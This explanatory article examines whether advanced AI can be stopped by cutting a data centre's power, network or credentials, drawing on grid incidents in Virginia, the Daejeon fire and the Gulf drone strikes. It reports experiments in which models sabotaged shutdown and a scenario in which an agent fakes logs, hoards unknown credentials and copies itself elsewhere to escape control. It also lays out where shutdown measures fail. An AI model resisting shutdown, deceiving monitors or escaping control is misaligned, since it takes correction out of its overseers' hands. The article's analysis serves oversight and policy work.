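# Can advanced AI be stopped by cutting off a data centre's power or access?

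## What an AI data centre depends on and who can switch it off

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network connections that keep them running. The AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run in such buildings. The user's phone or laptop only sends the question and shows the answer. People often respond to warnings about dangerous AI by saying that if a system misbehaves, somebody can cut its power or its connection. Shutdown means stopping an AI system from running and then keeping it stopped, which can be the harder part. "Kill switch" is the popular name for any mechanism or legal power that does this quickly, whether or not it involves a physical switch.

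People mostly argued about this in the abstract until two episodes in the summer of 2026, which are the starting point for *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser.) Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Neither the government's order nor Hugging Face's response relied on a law written for AI.

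Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, and on 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom of California told a panel of experts to consider a kill switch for advanced systems, about two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required one, as The Indian Express (2026) reported. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes President Trump as saying that people will "always have something to stop them", but objects that powerful systems run across many machines, so there is no single plug to pull. Each of those machines still needs power and several other things to work, however, and somebody controls each of those things.

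### The path of one request

A user's request to a chatbot crosses the cables of several network carriers before it reaches a data centre. Each carrier can drop traffic on its own cables, but a large site normally connects through more than one carrier. Cutting every connection would isolate the system, but the machines inside would keep computing.

Next the service checks who is asking, using a login or, for a business customer, a key (in effect a long password that one program presents to another). A developer that sells directly to the public controls this check. Where another firm, the deployer, has built the product, the deployer controls its own users' accounts and the developer controls the deployer's key, so either can refuse access. This is about the most precise switch there is because it can shut out one customer without affecting the rest, but it leaves everything behind the login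 running.

Perez emphasises that an agent also includes a conventional program, separate from the model, that acts on the model's output. The model only produces output. When a user asks it to send an email, it outputs a request to send one, and the program, which holds the password to the email account, sends it. The model and the program usually run on servers belonging to different firms. If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the deployer shuts down the program's server, the model keeps answering everybody else, and somebody can restart the program on another machine. Neither shutdown reverses emails already sent or payments already made.

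A data centre also depends on its servers and their chips. Some developers own these, but many rent them from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, which can stop the machines it rents out. Renting can put a model partly out of its developer's reach. For example, AWS sells access to other firms' models through its Bedrock service. In each region where Bedrock operates, AWS keeps one account per developer and copies the developer's software for running the model into it. Developers have no access to those accounts, according to AWS's *data protection* guidance. A developer that wanted to remove its model from Bedrock quickly would presumably have to ask AWS.

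The chips cannot run a model without its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. A server loads this file from storage into the chips' memory and runs the model from there. Deleting the stored file therefore doesn't stop a server that has already loaded it. The file also remains in storage if the server is stopped. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model. Some developers share their weights only with a few partners, while others publish them and cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

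The building's operator provides both power and cooling. NVIDIA's DGX B300, a current server with eight AI chips, draws 14.5 kW. NVIDIA gives its heat output as about 49,500 BTU per hour, which is also 14.5 kW, so practically all the electricity becomes heat. The server needs intake air between 10 and 30 °C, so if the operator stopped cooling the room, the machines would soon stop.

A data centre draws electricity from a utility through the operator's own equipment, with batteries and generators as backup if the grid fails. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance with an AI treaty, describes unplugging a data centre as disconnecting both the primary and the backup supply. This also cuts off any unrelated computing in the building, whoever it belongs to. The operator, unlike the utility, can instead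 unplug particular chips or servers and leave the rest of the site running.

Governments control almost none of these switches. Perez points out that a regulator has to get a private firm to act at these points.

A single copy of a model running on one server needs its weights in memory, chips, cooling and power, and losing any of these stops it. So the popular claim that cutting the power stops an AI is correct for a single copy. Stopping the model is harder when a second copy runs somewhere else, with its own hardware and power and different people in charge.

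### Six steps from a warning to a power cut

The fullest attempt to rank these switches is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. It covers what US authorities could do about a loss of control, when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. It arranges the responses in order of escalation, with cutting the power last because it is the costliest and least precise.

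| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and revocation of credentials (passwords, keys, accounts) | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials that no human knows about |
| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
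| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private firms must all act, one missed path is enough to spoil the effort, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

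Everything below the top row depends on somebody noticing, and public figures on monitoring are not very reassuring. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 of the 40 every time, Axios reports. Because the attacks were staged, the test gives little evidence of how often a real one would escape detection, but a developer could hardly count on an early warning.

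Revoking credentials, by contrast, works well on the credentials an operator has listed. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software firm Salesforce, already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. The company claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true for accounts the operator issued, but Colgan and colleagues worry about accounts that an agent has opened for itself. They write that agents in testing have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

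Their worked scenario shows how several steps can fail in fairly ordinary circumstances. A developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm for private use. The firm adapts the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity at a colocation data centre, a building where several customers keep their machines. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware, so the developer cannot switch the agent off. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates more credentials, of which nobody has a complete list. The firm's monitoring misses this because the agent supplies it with false logs. By the time anyone outside notices, the only parties left who might cut the agent off are the building's operator, the network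 carriers and the electricity company, and none of them knows much about the AI system.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier steps might all be unavailable. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act. The agent may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or the people involved may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could bring about all four on purpose, by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

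How far that answer holds depends on whether AI systems would resist being shut down, and the evidence on this is mixed. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. He also cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time, among the lowest rates for any kind of misbehaviour in that test. In his view, such behaviour is possible, but nobody has shown that it is common. Thorstad (2026) goes further in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, arguing that the existing arguments that malfunctioning agents would be hard to shut down need substantial extra assumptions and evidence before they can support fears of an existential catastrophe.

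The ladder does not depend on the strong version, though. Even a system with no inclination to resist would be harder to stop if a licence left the developer without a switch, an operator did not answer the phone, or a generator started when the grid failed. Hostile behaviour would make each of these problems worse, but it is mainly needed to explain why they would all happen together.

### Few training sites, many serving sites

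Training produces a model, and training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips working together for weeks or months. Serving means running the finished model for users. A site for frontier training needs land and a large grid connection and takes a long time to build, so it is hard to hide, and only a few companies can pay for one. Serving needs far less computing. Colgan and colleagues, writing about shutdown, conclude that the sites that could run a system are therefore "more numerous, smaller and less visible" than those that could have produced it.

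If a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each takes 8 bits (one byte), its weights take up 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). Engineers often compress finished models to 4 bits per parameter, which shrinks the file to 0.5 TB with some loss of quality.

Each chip in the eight-chip server above has 288 gigabytes of memory, so together they hold 8 × 288 = 2,304 gigabytes, or 2.3 TB. (NVIDIA's product page lists 2.1 TB for the same machine, possibly because it uses binary units, in which 2.3 decimal terabytes come to about 2.1.) The 8-bit model fits with more than half of the memory left over, and the 4-bit model takes up less than a quarter. The server uses the rest as working memory for conversations in progress, but a single machine can still run the model. The server stands about 44 cm high, weighs 168 kg and draws 14.5 kW, roughly as much as two home chargers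 for electric cars.

The largest AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts. A 300 MW site uses as much power as about 20,000 of these servers, not counting cooling. A utility or a satellite company can easily spot a load that large, but the 14.5 kW drawn by one server would go unnoticed in any office block or university computing room.

Large sites still matter. One server can handle only so many conversations at once, so a service with millions of users needs a great many servers. A single copy of a harmful system on one server can likewise do only so much work in a day, so switching off the big sites would sharply reduce how much a widely copied system could do. Removing the system would require reaching every copy, and the chance of success falls quickly as the number of sites grows. If a model runs at 20 sites and the authorities have a 95% chance of stopping it at each, independently of the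 others, their chance of stopping it at all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

### Three conditions for a shutdown

A switch is useful only if people can find the system, the person with the switch acts in time, and the system stays off. The same conditions apply to a fire, a government order or a cancelled cloud account, so these otherwise different cases can be compared. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a similar general requirement, that people can recognise a dangerous process and act while intervention can still work. Its analysis is conceptual and assigns no probabilities.

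An AI system is easy to find when a developer runs its own model in its own buildings, but may be impossible to find otherwise. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists the capacities that governments would need. According to the paper, shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward if they are confined to data centres, but tracing a rogue system to the hardware it runs on could be very difficult or "effectively impossible". Colgan and colleagues limit their case for a power cut to a moderately dangerous system on hardware that somebody can identify.

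Acting in time depends on people as much as equipment. Perez gives the example of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026 and whose clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button, which anyone may press without permission. He died ten days later. With AI, the hazard is harder to see and a company usually controls the stop button. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. This suggests that people often fail to act, but the incidents come from a database of harms, which would be unlikely to include cases where someone stopped the system early enough to prevent any harm.

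Companies may hesitate to shut down an AI because they would lose revenue. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams, and that developers who saw warning signs in their models explained them away. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June is only a partial counterexample, because it took a government order. Companies may also hesitate because a shutdown could harm bystanders, such as a hospital whose records are in the same building as a rogue agent. OpenAI has tried to deal with hesitation by making a pause the default. Under the procedure it adopted after the Hugging Face incident, as Axios describes it, an automated monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm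 within 30 minutes. The company says its goal is for shutdown for severe problems to work without human involvement.

Cutting a data centre's power may not keep an AI system off. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reports, in its account of the Brown paper, that a court order to disconnect a site might take long enough for an agent to copy itself elsewhere. The system can also be restarted at the original site, because cutting the power clears the chips' memory but leaves the weights on the storage drives. When the power returns, an operator, or a script that restarts services after an outage, can load them again.

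## Cutting grid power: the Virginia data centres of July 2024

Nobody has reported a utility cutting off a data centre to stop an AI system. But large groups of data centres in northern Virginia have dropped off the grid three times since July 2024, which gives good evidence of what would happen if a utility tried. Each time, a fault occurred on a high-voltage line and the data centres' own equipment disconnected them. Grid power stopped and backup power took over, so the effect on the machines inside was much the same as if the utility had cut the supply. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centres running without the grid, and they call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop".

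### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which diverts surges into the ground, failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. The failure caused a short circuit, and protective equipment disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Many short circuits on overhead lines clear by themselves, so the equipment then tries to reconnect the line. It tried once from both ends at the same time, then twice more from each end. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit, making six in 82 seconds. Each lasted at most 66 milliseconds, but the voltage in the surrounding area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal each time.

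This account comes from *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. NERC found that the line's protection had worked properly. Over the same period, though, about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared from the grid, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. All of it came from data centres. No utility had disconnected them; their own equipment had detected the voltage dips and moved the load to backup power.

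Most of the load, about 1,260 MW, disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first. It did not return for hours. NERC learned from the data centres' owners about a protective scheme that counts dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three within a minute, the scheme moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. Presumably its designers reasoned that a supply with three dips in a minute might be about to fail altogether.

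The review does not give the number of sites. Bauer's NERC slide presentation, *Data Center Event* (2025), counted about 60 separate data-centre loads on 25 to 30 substations, with losses ranging from 2 MW to 85 MW. A Wall Street Journal report, reposted by alchristie in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, counted about 70 data centres. The two sources may have counted campuses with several buildings differently.

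Power stations were now producing more electricity than customers were using. This raised the grid's frequency from its normal 60 cycles per second (hertz) to 60.047, and it took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off local capacitor banks, which raise voltage. Neither change endangered the grid. Reconnecting the data centres caused no significant trouble either, although NERC warns that it could in future if a lot of load returns uncontrolled. A government that wanted to disconnect many large sites at once would therefore need to involve the grid operator beforehand, and again when reconnecting them.

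NERC was investigating the grid, so its review does not cover whether any servers failed during the switch to backup or how much of the computing was AI. The owners had moved the machines to backup systems built to keep them running and left them there for hours, which suggests that the machines stayed on.

### Larger events since

On 17 February 2025 another high-voltage line malfunctioned in Virginia, and roughly 40 data centres switched to backup power, according to the Journal. PJM, the regional grid operator, puts the lost load at about 1,500 MW, while Utility Dive reports NERC's figure as 1,800 MW. NERC also recorded a separate loss of 428 MW that month. In all of 2025, NERC counted two losses of data-centre load above 1,000 MW and many more above 100 MW, according to the American Public Power Association. Mike Bryson, a senior vice president at PJM, told the Journal that the Virginia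 events had caused concern but no emergency, and wondered what would happen if the loss were 3,000 or 5,000 MW.

At 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW moved to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage on the grid, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 MW to leave it too. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of the electricity its customers were using. (The two groups add up to slightly more, perhaps because some load had already returned.) PJM's operators reduced generation and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, while NERC's standards allow 30. In PJM's presentation on the incident, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) calls it the largest load transfer PJM has experienced.

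The second group matters for anyone planning a deliberate cut, because disconnecting one large site, or several close together, could unintentionally push neighbouring data centres onto backup power too. But the grid coped with losing 3,800 MW without notice, so this risk seems more a reason for care than a barrier to a shutdown.

Regulators have responded by trying to keep data centres connected. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) concluded that the risks from large computing loads required immediate action, and in May 2026 NERC issued an alert on the steps it considers essential. On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for such loads by the end of the year. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the July event that the data centres were "disconnecting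 too early". PJM expects rules in 2027 on how large a dip a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting.

None of this would make a deliberate power cut more effective. A data centre adjusted to tolerate a 60-millisecond dip will still start its generators when the supply stays off.

### From batteries to diesel

Shalin Savalia, an AWS engineer who designs power systems for data centres, describes the switch to backup in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. When the voltage sags, an electronic switch operates in a fraction of a cycle (less than 17 milliseconds at 60 hertz). The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) then feeds the servers from its batteries, and the generators receive a signal to start. The data centre keeps computing "without dropping a transaction", often with no noise or other sign of the change.

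Some data centres have a few large UPS units of 2 to 5 MW each, while others have thousands of small ones of 3 or 4 kW in the equipment racks. According to NERC's review, the batteries only have to last through a brief disturbance or until a generator is running. A third design replaces the batteries with a flywheel, whose momentum keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. After a brief dip, battery systems normally return to the grid automatically, but somebody usually has to switch a flywheel system back by hand.

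The generators also have to power the cooling equipment, which is sensitive to voltage dips. Data-centre companies told NERC that cooling is critical after a disturbance.

Once the generators are running, the limit is fuel. A litre of diesel holds about 10 kWh of energy, and a large generator turns a little over a third of that into electricity, so it burns about 0.27 litres for every kWh it supplies. For a data centre drawing 100 MW, or 100,000 kW:

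100,000 kW × 0.27 litres per kWh = 27,000 litres per hour

27,000 litres per hour × 48 hours = 1,296,000 litres

Running for two days therefore takes about 1.3 million litres of fuel. Once its tanks ran dry, the site would need a 30,000-litre tanker to arrive a little more often than every 70 minutes to keep running. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres for reliability, recommends 72 hours of backup for its third tier and 96 for its fourth and highest, according to Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield in *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection*. At 100 MW, that is 1.9 million and 2.6 million litres. Operators may store less, especially if they have delivery contracts.

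Cutting grid power could eventually stop a large site if the authorities also stopped fuel deliveries to its backup generators, but it would probably take days. Unless somebody cut the network too, that would leave ample time to copy the model weights elsewhere. A 1-terabyte file of weights crosses a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes.

Fuel constrains a small site even less. The eight-chip server that can hold a trillion-parameter model draws 14.5 kW, so at the same rate per kilowatt-hour it needs about 4 litres an hour, not counting cooling. A 200-litre drum would run it for two days.

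### Backup at AI training sites

Developers have an economic reason to give training halls less backup power than ordinary cloud halls. A training run saves its progress at intervals, so after a power cut the developer can resume from the last save. A bank's payment system cannot stop and resume this way without customers noticing. A developer in a hurry might well prefer to spend money on chips rather than backup generators.

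There is little evidence that developers back up their training halls. Morstyn and colleagues write that data centres for both training and serving AI generally aim for the Uptime Institute's third or fourth tier, which allow about 95 and 26 minutes of downtime a year respectively. The target for grids in the US and Europe is only 99.90% to 99.97% availability, or several hours without power a year, so a training hall with no backup would miss either tier's target. But a count of installed generators would be stronger evidence than these aims, and some training halls may have much less backup than the tiers imply.

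Backup power at AI sites may also be less dependable than it was designed to be. During training, all the chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, sometimes within milliseconds. *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, a Bloomberg report by Malik based on interviews with more than three dozen power specialists, describes batteries and generators that malfunctioned or wore out far sooner than expected. Some small gas engines had broken cranks, and one person said that turbines at Colossus, AI developer xAI's data centre in Memphis, had cracked. The report doesn't establish how often backup would fail in a real outage.

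If training halls turn out to have little backup power, utilities would have more control over the training of new models than over the use of existing ones. Cutting the power to such a hall would halt a training run within minutes, but it would not affect a finished model already serving users from other buildings.

### When the data centre has its own power station

Backup generators run during an outage, whereas on-site generation supplies a data centre in normal operation. A utility cannot cut the power to a site that makes all its own electricity.

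Colossus came close to this at first. Morstyn and colleagues report that xAI built it in 112 days, with 15 gas turbines providing 150 MW and a grid connection of only 8 MW. The utility could have cut off about 5% of that supply. xAI has since added another 150 MW of grid connection, so Colossus now depends much more on the grid. Other developers may also start with on-site power and add grid power later. The main attraction of on-site power is speed, since a new data centre in the US or Europe can wait more than five years for a grid connection. Once the connection is in place, grid electricity is usually cheaper.

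Few data centres rely mainly on on-site power so far. Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells for on-site power and so has a commercial interest in its growth, forecasts that 27% of data centres will do so by 2030, compared with 1% at the time of the forecast. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites Occam Edge, a firm that analyses infrastructure risk, which counted 12 projects with on-site power as the main supply. Their announced capacity totals about 10.6 GW, but companies may never build some of it.

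Most of these sites would burn gas, which arrives by pipeline, so the pipeline's owner and the officials who license it gain some of the influence that the utility loses. In July 2026 New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline meant to supply fuel cells at Project Jupiter, a planned 2.5 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI. Axios reports that this could contribute to a delay of years. But refusing a pipeline to a site that doesn't exist yet is much easier than shutting one that is running. A week later an off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel instead. If the authorities cut off the gas to a site like that, they would have to wait for the diesel to run out, just as they would after cutting off grid power elsewhere.

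### Texas Senate Bill 6 and other disconnection rules

Grid operators can already cut off customers when demand threatens to exceed supply. This is called load shedding, and it prevents a wider collapse. It has traditionally meant blackouts for whole neighbourhoods, but several US authorities now want data centres to be cut off first.

In June 2025, Texas became the first state to pass a law on emergency power cutoffs, Senate Bill 6. According to GCN's *States consider emergency cutoffs as AI strains power grid* (2025), the law has utilities disconnect large consumers such as data centres when demand is excessive, so that homes and hospitals keep their supply. GCN reported that PJM and the Southwest Power Pool, which covers the Great Plains, were also discussing the idea.

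PJM has since obtained such powers through temporary orders from the US Department of Energy. During a cold spell in January 2026, an order allowed PJM to direct data centres and other large customers onto their backup generation if needed to avoid outages for others. The Cape Gazette reports that PJM never used it. In the summer, another order directed transmission line owners, as a last resort, to curtail large loads that had backup generation. On the evening of 2 July, PJM warned such customers around Washington, Baltimore and northern Virginia that they might have to switch to their generators within 15 minutes, according to S&P Global. ReliabilityFirst, the regional reliability body, confirms that PJM did not go on to require this. *The Record We Won't Know for Sixty Days*, published in a power industry newsletter (kilovar1959, 2026), counts this as the third time that year that PJM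 had asked for the authority and received it. PJM has now written a standing procedure for such requests into its operating manual.

These rules are meant to reduce demand on the grid, so a data centre can comply fully by switching to its own generators. The 15 minutes' notice gives it time to switch without interrupting any computing. The summer order covered only loads with backup generation, so it did not apply to data centres that would have shut down without grid power. Even under the Texas law, a site with generators could presumably start them as soon as the utility disconnected it. The measures also end when the shortage does, and the customers then return to the grid.

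They may also make data centres harder to stop from outside. FERC has told six grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large loads, including options for customers willing to cut their use when asked. Savalia argues in Power Magazine that agreeing to such cuts is now the fastest way for a data centre to get power. A developer could meet this commitment by pausing its computing, which might be acceptable for training. A developer with paying users would have good reason to install enough generation to keep running without the grid.

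A utility that disconnected a data centre during a power shortage would be using an established procedure, but Colgan and colleagues find no comparable route for officials who want to cut the power quickly because of what a computer inside is doing. Heatmap therefore describes the problem as mainly legal, with technical obstacles such as backup power second. This ordering seems right for a small site without generators, where a lawful order would be enough to stop the machines, but a large site with full fuel tanks could keep computing even if the order arrived within the hour.

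### The emergency power-off inside the building

Many data centres have an emergency power-off, a control that disconnects the equipment in a room from every source of electricity, including the batteries and generators. It is meant for fires, floods and electrical accidents, when people need to know that the circuits are dead.

The US government's catalogue of security measures for computer systems includes an emergency power shutoff. Open Security Architecture's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff* reproduces an older edition of the entry, which calls for a way to cut power to malfunctioning or threatened equipment without anyone having to approach it. The catalogue applies this to systems of moderate and high importance. For systems of high importance, the organisation must also protect the control against accidental or unauthorised use, since one mistaken press could cut power to every customer's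 equipment in the room.

Under the entry, the organisation decides who has authority to use the control. In practice, that is presumably the operator's on-duty staff and, in a fire, the fire service. The utility has no access to the control. On Colgan and colleagues' ladder, using it would count as a shutdown of the facility by its operator.

An operator who knows which servers the system is using can switch off just those. The emergency control is more useful when nobody knows which servers those are, or when there is no time to find out. Each control may cover only one room, so shutting down a campus with many halls could require many people to act at once.

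## Losing a whole data centre: the Daejeon fire of 2025

The Virginia data centres kept running when they lost grid power, but a battery fire on 26 September 2025 completely stopped the South Korean government data centre in Daejeon, run by the National Information Resources Service (NIRS). All 709 government systems in the building went down, and restoring the last of them took 95 days. The fire shows how a sudden, complete stop affects everyone who depends on a data centre, although nobody was trying to shut down an AI system.

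### Ten hours from fire to full stop

The building's UPS batteries stood in the same room as servers. NIRS had recognised the danger after a 2022 fire at a private data centre in Pangyo, and was having the batteries moved to the basement. South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection (BAI) published its findings in September 2026. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), the work had passed through subcontractors to two firms that were not registered for electrical construction. They dismantled battery racks without fully cutting the power and left cable terminals poorly insulated, and the auditors presume that sparks between two racks started the fire. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that the fire agency had wanted to inspect the building five months before the fire, but an official there refused because the server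 rooms were a security zone.

The fire began at about 20:15, and power to the burning room went off at 23:02. Staff shut down the building's systems between 02:50 and 06:20 the next morning, finishing about ten hours after the fire started. This timeline comes from *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), the plan by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee for rebuilding government computing.

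Some of that delay was probably sensible, since an orderly shutdown protects data. But the auditors found that NIRS had not followed its own manual, which called for steps such as cutting power to the room before firefighters arrived. Staff also asked the firefighters to avoid using water because they were worried about the equipment. They hesitated even though they could see the fire and controlled the building, so an official who wanted a site switched off because of what a computer inside was doing could expect at least as much reluctance.

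### The systems that did not burn

The fire destroyed 96 systems, all in one room. Another 551 were shut down as a precaution, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). Their servers had not burned, but they could have overheated because the fire had disrupted the temperature and humidity controls. According to a Yonhap report from the next day, carried in Sakshi Post's *South Korea*, the 119 emergency service could no longer track callers' locations, Korea Post debit cards and money transfers failed, and the mobile identity system was down.

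Those two figures add up to 647. Two weeks later the government raised the total to 709, Sakshi Post reported on 12 October. If the authorities needed two weeks to count the systems in a government building, an official ordering an emergency power cut could hardly find out reliably within an hour who would be affected.

By then 260 of the 709 systems were working again. Staff had repaired the cooling on the lower floors by the morning of 28 September and began restarting systems that evening. But one room on the fifth floor had to be cleared of dust and didn't get its power back until 11 October. NIRS also had no plan that set recovery times by importance, so it worked first on the rooms with the worst damage. Of the 58 systems with the highest recovery priority, 12 took more than three weeks. Restoration at Daejeon finished on 14 November, and the last of 16 systems that NIRS moved to a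 centre in Daegu came back on 30 December. A study for the auditors estimated the damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), nearly six times NIRS's own estimate.

### What had a second copy

The committee's plan distinguishes several kinds of protection. The strongest is active-active, in which two data centres run the same system at once, so the service continues if one fails. In active-standby, a second centre keeps a system ready, and the service switches to it if the first fails. Storage replication copies only the data, so after a failure staff must rebuild the system on other servers. An ordinary backup is a stored copy of the data that may be hours or days old.

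NIRS had no active-active systems. Asia Economy's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server, and none of those 28 was among the 96 that burned. It is unclear how much the standby servers helped, because, according to the official account, every system in the building stopped.

TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* says that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups. The exception was G-Drive, which held about 858 terabytes of civil servants' working documents. Asia Economy reports that G-Drive could not be backed up externally because its storage was large and slow. About 191,000 civil servants at 74 agencies lost the files they had saved there.

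An AI model is much easier to back up than G-Drive, whose contents were more than 800 times as large as the weights of a trillion-parameter model. The hardware is harder to duplicate, and a second copy of the model can take over only if suitable chips are free somewhere else.

Running a second copy is expensive even for ordinary government systems. For 2026 the committee's plan lists 212 billion won for active-active protection of 13 systems and 94 billion won for storage replication of 121:

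212 billion ÷ 13 = 16.3 billion won per system

94 billion ÷ 121 = 0.78 billion won per system

The live second copy costs about 21 times as much, though this ratio is rough because the systems differ in size. In October 2026 the government said that its 76 most important systems would run at two sites and recover within an hour, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. South Korea already requires financial companies to restore their core business within three hours.

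### Two companies in one building

The Pangyo fire of October 2022 is the better comparison for an AI service, because it stopped two large internet companies at once. The building housed servers for Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, and Naver, which runs its main search engine. The fire began in a battery room and damaged some UPS equipment. The remaining power was shut off so firefighters could use water safely, and it stayed off for more than three days.

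Naver had copies at other data centres, and most of its main services were back within 20 minutes to 12 hours. Kakao's were down for 127 hours and 33 minutes. Choi and Cha report both figures from the government's investigation in *Announcement of Digital Service Disruption Investigation Results by Relevant Ministries*, along with about 105,000 damage claims against Kakao.

Kakao had a backup system at another site, but the authorisation to switch it on ran through servers in the Pangyo building, as Daum News' *ICT Ministry completes its probe of Kakao service outage* explains. An AI service could have the same weakness. If it ran in twenty places but relied on one site for its logins or management tools, cutting off that site could stop the service everywhere. Anyone trying to shut it down could not count on this, however. The government told Kakao to duplicate those functions, and any developer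 that cares about reliability has the same reason to do so.

### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck AWS data centres in the Gulf. AWS confirmed that two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had been "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). At one UAE site, the fire service shut off the power supply and the generators, according to Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted* (2026).

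AWS groups its data centres into availability zones, which are meant to fail independently, and groups the zones into regions. Many customers protect themselves by using two zones in one region. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this failed in the UAE because drone strikes disabled two of the region's three zones at the same time. The third zone kept running, but w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* quotes AWS as saying that some services in it were affected because they depended on the other two.

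Customers who could move to another region did much better. EnterpriseAM, a business news service and itself a customer, reports that the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery service Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and the financial firms Alaan and Hubpay were among the services that failed or slowed down and then recovered. It says services came back as they moved to AWS facilities in Europe, the US and Asia. Careem moved overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. EnterpriseAM moved its own website and restored the missing data by hand. The app and contact centre of ADCB, a bank in Abu Dhabi, were still down at the time of EnterpriseAM's report.

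A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS said in September it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had moved by then, using backups or, in the UAE, data they could still reach.

Laws can make it harder to move data abroad. The UAE generally has strict rules about where domestic companies keep their data, but it allowed some of them to move data abroad while AWS made repairs, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. A government that required an AI system to stay within its borders would make the system easier to shut down, but also easier to lose by accident.

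### Who a blunt shutdown would hurt

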